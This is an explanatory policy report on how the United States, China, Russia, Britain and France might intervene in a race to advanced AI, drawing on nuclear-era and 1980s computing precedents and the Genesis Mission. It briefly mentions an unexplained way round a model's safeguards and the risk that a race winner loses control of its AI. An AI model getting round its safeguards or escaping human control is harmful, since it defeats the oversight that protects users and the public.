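# How the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France Would Intervene in a Race to Advanced AI

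## What an AI race is and how a state can step into one

An AI race is a competition to be first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the standing of whoever holds it. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no settled definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar by measuring AGI against the most competent humans. It also cites researchers who think AGI is already here, and a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put even odds on machines outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It is different from "Super Intelligence", the name US agencies have had to use for all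 AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

### Who is racing

Nearly all the competitors are companies. The leading ones, known as frontier labs, train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In late November 2026 the ranking firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 highest among public models, at 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Points do not convert into time, so analysts estimate the gap in months separately. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months that November, and ChinaTalk's *If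 US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven months.

The gap in compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is much wider. Wang puts US capacity at about seven times China's. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production data and shows that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure is uncertain because it leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up roughly a third of China's total on Epoch's median estimate. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's stock. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single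 lab*, counts three American champions and dozens of Chinese contenders. Washington could therefore reach most of its frontier capacity through a few companies, while Beijing has many more to deal with.

Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are racing towards the same goal. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI policy, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's policy focus. American policy has been inconsistent. Washington loosened its chip controls to let Nvidia sell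 its H200 processors to China under certain conditions, and later in 2026 tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms.

AI companies have begun to ask for government intervention. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have authority to block the training or release of models, and OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, saying it would impose fixed costs that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by that date.

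### Why the five permanent members

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Each has nuclear weapons and a large intelligence service, so each can threaten, spy on or disrupt a foreign project in ways that most states cannot. Each also has a veto, so the Council cannot impose limits on AI, or authorize force to uphold them, against the will of any of the five. The companies that own the leading frontier labs are based in the United States and China. One of those labs, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

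Russia, Britain and France start from a much weaker position. France was once a leader in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* shows that it had only a marginal place among AI clusters by May 2025. This is because large technology companies, most of them American, now build the big machines. Some states outside the five have more to bargain with. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which makes it more important to the supply of compute than Britain, France or Russia, but it has no veto and no nuclear deterrent.

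### The channels of intervention

Most of the ways a state can intervene in an AI race fall into seven channels. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, gives examples of the first five in his summer 2026 essay for The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

- A state can pay for research and capacity. The Chinese agency that oversees central state-owned firms, SASAC, presses those firms to invest more in compute.
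- It can buy as a military customer. Anthropic put its Claude models into classified American systems, then clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over which military uses to allow.
- It can gather intelligence on rivals and put AI to work in its own spying. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.
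- It can control access and release. In 2026 the US government had access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, restricted for a time after reports of a way round the model's safeguards.
- It can take ownership, in whole or in part. Washington holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has shown interest in stakes in the AI labs.
- It can deny inputs to rivals. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how Asian data centres rent capacity to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases for want of chips, as Tom's Hardware relates.
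- It can sabotage. Rendall and colleagues discuss cyberattacks on a rival's programme and strikes on its data centres, but as possibilities, with no case to report.

Release controls and ownership have the most effect on companies within a state's own borders. A government without a frontier lab on its soil can restrict what foreign firms sell in its market, but it cannot directly control what they train abroad. Britain can apply its laws to Google DeepMind's work in London, but not to what the American parent does elsewhere. For Russia and France, and to a large extent for Britain, money, military purchasing, intelligence and obstruction are therefore more practical means.

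### Triolo's stages and triggers

Triolo expects the American government to move through these channels gradually, and he calls a sudden takeover of a lab implausible. In his first stage, visibility, the state learns what the labs are doing through mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters, incident reports and security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain access to frontier training runs, hold back certain deployments, limit dangerous functions to trusted users and restrict the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The third, operational integration, involves classified development work, labs that depend on defence and intelligence contracts, government direction of computing capacity, priority access to chips and power, and secure sites for selected models. Hard nationalization, in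 which the state takes the company or its assets, becomes a serious option only if all these measures disappoint the government or a crisis breaks out.

He names four triggers that could push Washington up to operational integration or past it:

- a model crosses a recognized threshold of capability, for instance in finding unknown software flaws, in biological engineering or in doing AI research by itself;
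- the government loses visibility, because it learns of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override the supplier;
- a geopolitical shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American advantage.

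This is one analyst's scheme, and events have not followed its order. Claude was being used in classified systems, which belongs to the operational integration stage, while the labs' reporting to the government was still largely voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to license models and offered the labs a voluntary 30-day channel for showing them to officials before release. The stages work better as a description of kinds of control than as a timetable. The triggers are also broad enough to fit many outcomes. Triolo regards Mythos as an early version of the capability trigger, but it was followed only by a voluntary scheme and one temporary restriction, well short of a seizure.

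Triolo's reasons for expecting private ownership to last are more persuasive than the sequence. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no court could settle quickly, and the labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that a ministry would struggle to run. He expects something like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and government priority in a crisis. This is also called soft nationalization, in which the state gains control over a company's work through contracts, rules, access and security demands, without owning it. Triolo is writing about the American system, and he treats China separately, as a state that can steer its companies without seizing them.

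### Why states feel drawn in

A government's reasons for stepping in, rather than leaving all this to the market, start with the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a confrontation. According to Triolo, Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values stand in the way of national security. American analysts conclude from Beijing's steering of its labs that China has effectively nationalized them. Each interpretation gives that side a reason to tie its own labs more closely to the state, which then confirms the other side's suspicion.

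Measuring the lead does not ease the pressure to race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. In practice, she finds, the answer is the larger the better. If she is right, no lead would be large enough for the US to feel safe holding back.

The argument also assumes that Chinese labs would keep the same pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes this. Chinese labs save effort by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind instead of six or seven. If so, an American sprint would speed up Chinese labs too. The estimate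 can't settle the matter, because nobody has observed Chinese labs working without these advantages, but it does weaken the claim that a pause simply hands the lead to Beijing.

A lead of months seems worth fighting over because it could become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. The argument is that AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, each advance would speed up the next in what writers call an intelligence explosion, and a small head start would become a large gap in ability. The leader would then turn that ability into weapons or defences that rivals could not answer. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of six to nine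 months would equal five to seven and a half years of ordinary progress. The leader gets the full benefit of that lead only if the rival learns nothing from it in the meantime and the leader can build what its AI designs. Sceptics doubt both conditions, because spies may steal the advance and new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before an army can use them.

The military part of the argument concerns strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or rushing to arm. This depends largely on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Some analysts fear that a very advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to weaken retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and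 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that, whoever is right, fear of a disarming strike, even if mistaken, can make leaders quick to use force in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may look at the same balance and each believe that it would win.

A state might attack to stop a rival's AI project, since states have fought preventive wars when they feared that another was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that one would. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to end the programme, and the two leading countries can destroy each other. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep the balance from shifting. Some thinkers hope the threat of attack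 can serve as a deterrent, with each side holding back because the other would otherwise disable its project.

A government might also step in because it fears the technology itself. The most distinctive warning in Rendall and colleagues' paper is that the winner of a race may lose control of what it has built, because haste takes time and money away from safety research. A government's choice of channel depends on which fear is stronger. Leaders who worry mainly about a rival will fund and buy AI and deny the rival inputs, while those who worry mainly about losing control will restrict training and release, and will have some reason to want their rivals to do the same.

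### The case that no state needs a monopoly

The discussion so far treats AGI as a single object that somebody gets first. Others see AI as a general-purpose technology, an input to thousands of products, like electricity. Every tank and missile factory uses electricity, yet no great power has ever needed to keep it to itself. Armies buy the common input and guard the last few steps, the designs and data that turn it into a weapon. If AI is similar, a government can be a large and demanding customer and leave the industry in private hands.

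Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls AI the quintessential general-purpose technology. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons. He says he recommends his company's chips to his family but would recommend atomic bombs to nobody. Huang has a financial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips. Triolo also rejects the comparison, arguing in The Cairo Review that it can become self-fulfilling if it leads both governments to treat the labs as weapons projects.

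The comparison with electricity is less reassuring than it looks, however. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that the United States stepped into power generation when it needed electricity to make explosives. Cut off from the German method of making ammonia during the First World War, it turned to a process that used enormous amounts of current, and President Wilson had a dam and factories started at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress later refused to let Henry Ford have them, and the site became part of a public power authority. The government never monopolized electricity, but it took control of the part that the war had made scarce. The scarce parts of AI today are advanced chips, very large data centres and the weights of the best models. AI also differs from electricity in that it may come to design better versions of itself.

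The objection is strongest against outright ownership and much weaker against release controls, military purchasing or export restrictions, because a state can use those on an industry it does not want to own.

### What can make an intervention "likely"

No government has yet acted on a declared belief that a race to AGI was about to be won, so forecasts of what a government would do in that situation must rely on indirect evidence. Each kind of indirect evidence can mislead in a different way.

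The atomic bomb programmes are the most cited precedent for how states act under pressure. They make state takeovers look more common than they are, because people remember the technology that governments took over and forget the many they left to industry. Nuclear weapons also began as state projects, whereas AI companies already have the models, staff and customers.

A government's current conduct is better evidence of what it will tolerate and attempt, but it comes from a time when most leaders do not think the race is near its end. Much of that conduct is also secret. In the Fable 5 affair, the government published no evidence for its concern, so outsiders cannot tell how serious a danger prompted the restriction.

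A state might do more or less than its legal powers suggest. The Biden administration, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial output, to make AI developers share the results of safety tests, a use its drafters could not have had in mind. Statutes are an even poorer guide in China, where officials can work through party channels and informal guidance.

Officials state their plans with an audience in mind. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and Triolo reads it as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Plans also change quickly. In late May 2026 the White House pulled back an executive order on frontier models, then issued a modified version in June.

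Arguments from incentives, such as the security dilemma, can cover situations that have no precedent. But their conclusions are only as good as their premises, and small changes to those premises can reverse them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of superintelligence was a reason for the United States to race ahead, since a lead would give it time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues see much the same danger but recommend cooperation.

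Researchers use war games to observe what people choose when they play the roles of officials. The games are good at revealing options and misunderstandings that an essayist would miss. But the players face no real consequences for a wrong decision, the groups are usually small, and the designers often write the arrival of AGI into the scenario. Real leaders would first have to be convinced that it had arrived.

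## The atomic bomb and Strategic Computing as earlier state-run races

All five countries built their first atomic bombs in state-run programmes. The United States and Britain also funded large computing programmes in the 1980s, partly because they feared that Japan would build intelligent machines first. The bomb programmes reached their goal, but the American computing programme, Strategic Computing, did not, and its failure is as informative about state-run races as the better-known successes.

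### Who ran the five bomb programmes

The army ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers took charge of it in September 1942, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, took about 4%. At its peak the project took up about 0.4% of American GDP, a share the Apollo moon programme later matched, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020).

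Groves hired companies instead of seizing them. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and everything they made.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a committee that could take factories, materials and prison labourers from anywhere in the Soviet economy. In January 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They left the work to the Ministry of Supply, a civil department that bought weapons for the armed forces, and spent nearly £100 million without telling Parliament what it was for. France used its civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff were preparing for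 a bomb well before any cabinet announced that it wanted one. No French government set a date for the first test until April 1958.

In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Soviet engineers helped until the aid agreement began to break down in 1959. When the help ended, Moscow had still not delivered the key parts of a plutonium plant or the sample bomb it had promised. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that the programme cost about $4 billion in 1957 prices up to its first test.

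| State | Body in charge | Cost | Scientists and firms | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Army Corps of Engineers | About $2 billion to the end of 1945 | Universities and companies under contract, in state-owned plants | 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Special committee under Beria | No reliable figure | State institutes, prison labour, some German specialists | 29 August 1949 |
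| Britain | Ministry of Supply | Nearly £100 million by 1951 | Veterans of Los Alamos, industrial contractors | 3 October 1952 |
| France | Atomic Energy Commission | No agreed figure | Commission staff; Saint-Gobain helped build the plutonium works | 13 February 1960 |
| China | A state ministry under the party leadership | About $4 billion (estimate) | State institutes, Soviet help until about 1960 | 16 October 1964 |

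The United States tested its first bomb less than three years after Groves's appointment. The Soviet Union took four years from Beria's appointment, Britain nearly six from Attlee's decision to build a bomb, and China nearly ten from Mao's. Knowing that a bomb was possible did not make the later programmes quicker, because each country still had to find uranium and build the plants. None of the five governments had a private atomic industry to take over. Nobody was selling plutonium, and firms such as DuPont had no atomic products to protect.

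### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet Union was America's ally when it began to steal the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. The following year he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its materials and dimensions. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, independently passed on information about the design, so Moscow could compare the two accounts. Beria distrusted both his spies and his scientists and used each to check the other. He insisted on a copy of the American bomb for the first test, although Soviet physicists had ideas for a better one. They tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, in 1951.

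David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, judged that it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. His estimate implies that spying saved two or three years, while other historians put the saving at one or two. All of these estimates are informed guesses. The stolen papers shortened the design work, but uranium was still very scarce. Soviet teams found about a hundred tonnes of it in defeated Germany and used it in their first reactor, and their first large plutonium reactor did not start until June 1948. American intelligence still misjudged the pace, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953.

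### Sabotage in Norway

Germany's wartime reactor research depended on heavy water, which slows neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium. Nearly all of it came from one hydroelectric plant, at Vemork in southern Norway. British engineers tried to reach the plant in two gliders in November 1942, but both crashed, and the Germans killed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943, a small party of Norwegian commandos trained in Britain crossed a gorge, got into the basement and blew up the cells that produced the heavy water, along with about 500 kilograms of stock. They knew the layout from Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped design the plant.

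Production resumed within months. American bombers attacked in November 1943, killing more than twenty civilians. The Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany, but Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in February 1944, killing eighteen people. The Allies needed four operations over fifteen months to cut off one input from one site, even though they were already at war and had local help.

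It is doubtful that they gained much. The German army had concluded by 1942 that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know this and acted because they feared Germany was ahead.

### How Congress shut out Britain

Britain had good reason to consider itself a partner in the American project. Its scientists had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in August 1943 Churchill merged their work into the American effort under the Quebec Agreement. Roosevelt promised him in 1944 that the collaboration would continue after the war. Both commitments were secret, and Congress did not know about them when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission, gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and barred officials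 from sharing weapons information with any foreign country. News that year that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union made it harder for Britain to win an exception.

Attlee decided to build a bomb in the month the new law came into force. The cut-off delayed the British programme and made it more expensive, but British scientists could still use what they remembered. William Penney, who led the British design team, had worked at Los Alamos. The United States agreed to share weapons information again in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and no longer needed much of what it had asked for.

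### The plan to strike China

By 1963 American officials were watching China approach its first nuclear test. That January, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as mere talk, but Burr and Richelson show from declassified files that planning went much further.

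In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, including sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a blockade, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, thought overt force was unrealistic. He believed Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

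When his envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate the test ban, Kennedy therefore told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained. He could also hardly work with Washington against another communist state while trying to hold the communist movement together.

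The administration turned next to Taiwan. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington in September and proposed a commando raid using American transport. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without losing the aircraft. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier, but the CIA and Chiang agreed to set up a planning group. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

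The most thorough case against a strike came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. In a study of October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. Beijing would want the weapon mainly to deter an attack. His second study, in April 1964, compared an American air attack, a Taiwanese one, sabotage by agents already in China and a parachute raid from Taiwan. He saw one large benefit in destroying the sites, which was that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs of their own. Against that he set several objections:

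- American intelligence might not have found every important site.
- Success would buy perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.
- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later challenged this reasoning, arguing that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that the reasoning gave too little weight to the effect on other would-be nuclear powers. Before that, on 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, had accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to attack alone and unprovoked. He left open a joint operation with the Soviet Union, but when Bundy raised the subject ten days later, the Soviet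 ambassador assumed that China would get the bomb. The president was also campaigning for election as the peace candidate, though Burr and Richelson do not think anyone can say how much this influenced his decision.

The doubts about intelligence were well founded. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the Baotou site for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, although it had begun producing weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou intact. In late August the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year. The Americans learned that the bomb contained uranium only by analyzing debris from the explosion on 16 October.

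Washington then fell back on export controls to slow the Chinese programme. Five years later, when the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border, Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites but, like Washington, did not attack them.

### Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and use human language. The following year DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Strategic Computing programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the programme's total cost at just over $1 billion by 1993. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never had full access to the agency's files.

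Japan was only part of the reason for the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for large advances, and President Reagan wanted to spend more on military research. The Japanese threat helped win funding because many in Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet one.

Kahn wanted to build up the whole field and see which uses emerged. His director, Robert Cooper, needed products that he could describe to Congress and the armed services. Kahn thought it close to a fool's errand to promise particular machines from uncertain research, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, but Cooper's approach sold the plan. He chose three demonstration projects, each meant to appeal to one of the services, as a review in Issues in Science and Technology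 notes:

- For the army, the Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to find its own way across country. DARPA cancelled it short of its goals, but National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with the next major advance in outdoor robot driving. Carnegie Mellon University continued the work with its own vehicles.
- For the air force, the Pilot's Associate was supposed to help a pilot in flight. It yielded some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too.
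- For the navy, the battle management project produced two expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem. The navy used them for planning and analysis, which made this the one clear success of the three.

Other gains included a speech system called Sphinx, which by late 1989 could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. The programme also helped prove that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel could be practical. By some accounts, a logistics-planning tool called DART was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

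Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman blame a failure to connect the parts. Cooper's projects needed chips, machines and software to mature together, and the software did not keep up. Computer vision could not reliably turn millions of data points into a picture of what lay ahead. Expert systems worked when engineers built them for one job, but nobody built a general version that every project could use. The new parallel machines were very fast, but most AI problems of the time were poorly suited to them because the steps had to be done in order.

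Poor management made matters worse. DARPA tried at least eight schemes for running the programme, and Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. Budget cuts over the next two years hit Strategic Computing hard, partly because Reagan protected his missile-defence programme from them. By the early 1990s, Strategic Computing's remaining leaders were pursuing computing speed for its own sake. DARPA let the programme lapse in June 1993 without announcing that it had missed its original goal.

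American politics also limited how far DARPA could favour particular companies. President Bush's administration removed the agency's director, Craig Fields, in 1990 after he put public money into a firm that was seeking Japanese investors. His critics called the investment industrial policy. Three years later Stephen Squires, who ran the agency's computer systems office, lost his post after congressional auditors found that DARPA had favoured two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines.

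If the purpose of Strategic Computing was to keep the United States ahead of Japan, that purpose was met, and the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman give much of the credit to other programmes and to private industry. They also report that even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought the Japanese were on the wrong track from the start. Fear of Japan had helped to raise a billion dollars for the programme, but it was a poor guide to how close Japan was.

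### Britain's Alvey programme

Britain responded to Japan in 1983 with the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom engineer whose committee had proposed it. Its budget was about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. Companies and universities formed joint projects in chip-making, software, expert systems and the design of easier-to-use computers. The state generally paid half of a company's costs. Unlike DARPA, which worked for the armed services, the Alvey directorate aimed mainly to strengthen civil industry, and the Ministry of Defence was a minority funder.

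British companies and universities learned to work together under Alvey, but Britain still had no computer industry able to match the American or Japanese ones. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A crash programme works only when people know what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas describe this as a problem's surface area, meaning how far researchers can divide it into parts that they can work on at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Ten years later physicists could list the tasks, from separating isotopes to shaping explosives, and Groves could give each to a different team. Levin and Maas regard Strategic Computing as a crash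 programme that began before researchers could list the tasks it required.

They thought in 2020 that AGI had probably not reached that stage either. Part of their evidence was that they expected investors to provide at least several billion dollars a year if success looked close, and no AI lab had raised that much. Labs have since raised far more. By this test, the field is much nearer to the point where more funding would speed up progress, although investors can misjudge that as easily as DARPA did.

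The atomic programmes also had an unmistakable goal. When China tested a bomb, eleven American monitoring stations picked up the electromagnetic pulse, and aircraft flying from Japan collected the debris. AGI has no comparable signal, and its definition remains in dispute. A government could wrongly believe that a rival had won, or fail to notice that one had. It could also change the goal, as DARPA did.

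Ownership is another difference. In the 1940s governments controlled the uranium and paid for the plants, so a company that joined was working on the state's project. A president who wanted a new Manhattan Project would have to bargain with companies that already own the chips and the models, or take their property. Groves's contracts with DuPont are only a limited precedent for either.

Espionage is a closer match. Fuchs and Hall could shorten the Soviet design work, but Beria still needed mines and reactors. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. The United States could also repeat its treatment of Britain after 1946, when Congress shut out its closest ally by statute. A similar law on advanced AI would hurt countries that rely on American models.

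The China debate makes it plausible that leaders would at least consider attacking a rival's AI project. American officials spent well over a year looking for a partner, a deniable method and a reliable list of targets, and found none. A reliable list of targets would be even harder to draw up for an AI project, because its researchers can work in several places and copies of a model can be stored in many data centres.

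## American public money and the proposal for a government-run AGI project

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Genesis is a programme to speed up science with AI. It has no mandate to build AGI, and its best models come from private labs. The government has also taken shares in chip companies, and Trump has talked of taking stakes in the labs. Some advisers and forecasters want or expect something much closer to the Manhattan Project, with the government running the effort to build AGI.

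### The Genesis Mission

The energy secretary is in charge of the Genesis Mission because his department runs the 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires him to build a shared computing platform where researchers can train models on federal scientific data. They are also to use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to test hypotheses and automate routine work. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

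The department had 60 days to list at least 20 suitable problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order set no budget, as Scientific American pointed out at the time, and made the 270-day deadline depend on what Congress would provide.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for projects that included a shared science cloud and a consortium to build scientific models, according to FedScoop. It opened a $293 million competition the following March, and in July it awarded $250 million to 278 teams from 342 institutions. The average award was about $900,000, although one three-year project to build nuclear facilities faster received $60 million. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports another $159 million in October for larger,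 second-phase projects. That brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Officials showed the platform publicly on 22 July in a recorded video that disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. A researcher signs in once and can then choose among frontier models, simulation tools and the laboratories' datasets without waiting for a purchase to go through. The video is weak evidence of how well the platform works, but it does show that, through Genesis, the government is assembling data, supercomputers and scientists around models that companies have already built.

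*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the mission's early partners. By late November 2026, companies had pledged a combined $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to models, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In-kind pledges are hard to compare with cash because a lab can value access to its own model as it likes.

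The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft of November 2026 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Until Congress agreed on a figure, the department had to run on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

The administration had also proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of American physics, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The cut was nearly as large as the sum the administration wanted for the new office, which may help explain the reports that Genesis was taking money from other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who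 directs the programme, disputed those reports, but he told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting what Genesis could do.

### Shares in chipmakers and AI labs

By December 2026 the US government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to let the government take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion.

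Little of that was new money. As IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) explains, $5.7 billion was grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidize chip-making, but had not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave programme, which pays for chips for the armed forces. The government converted the subsidy into shares without asking Congress.

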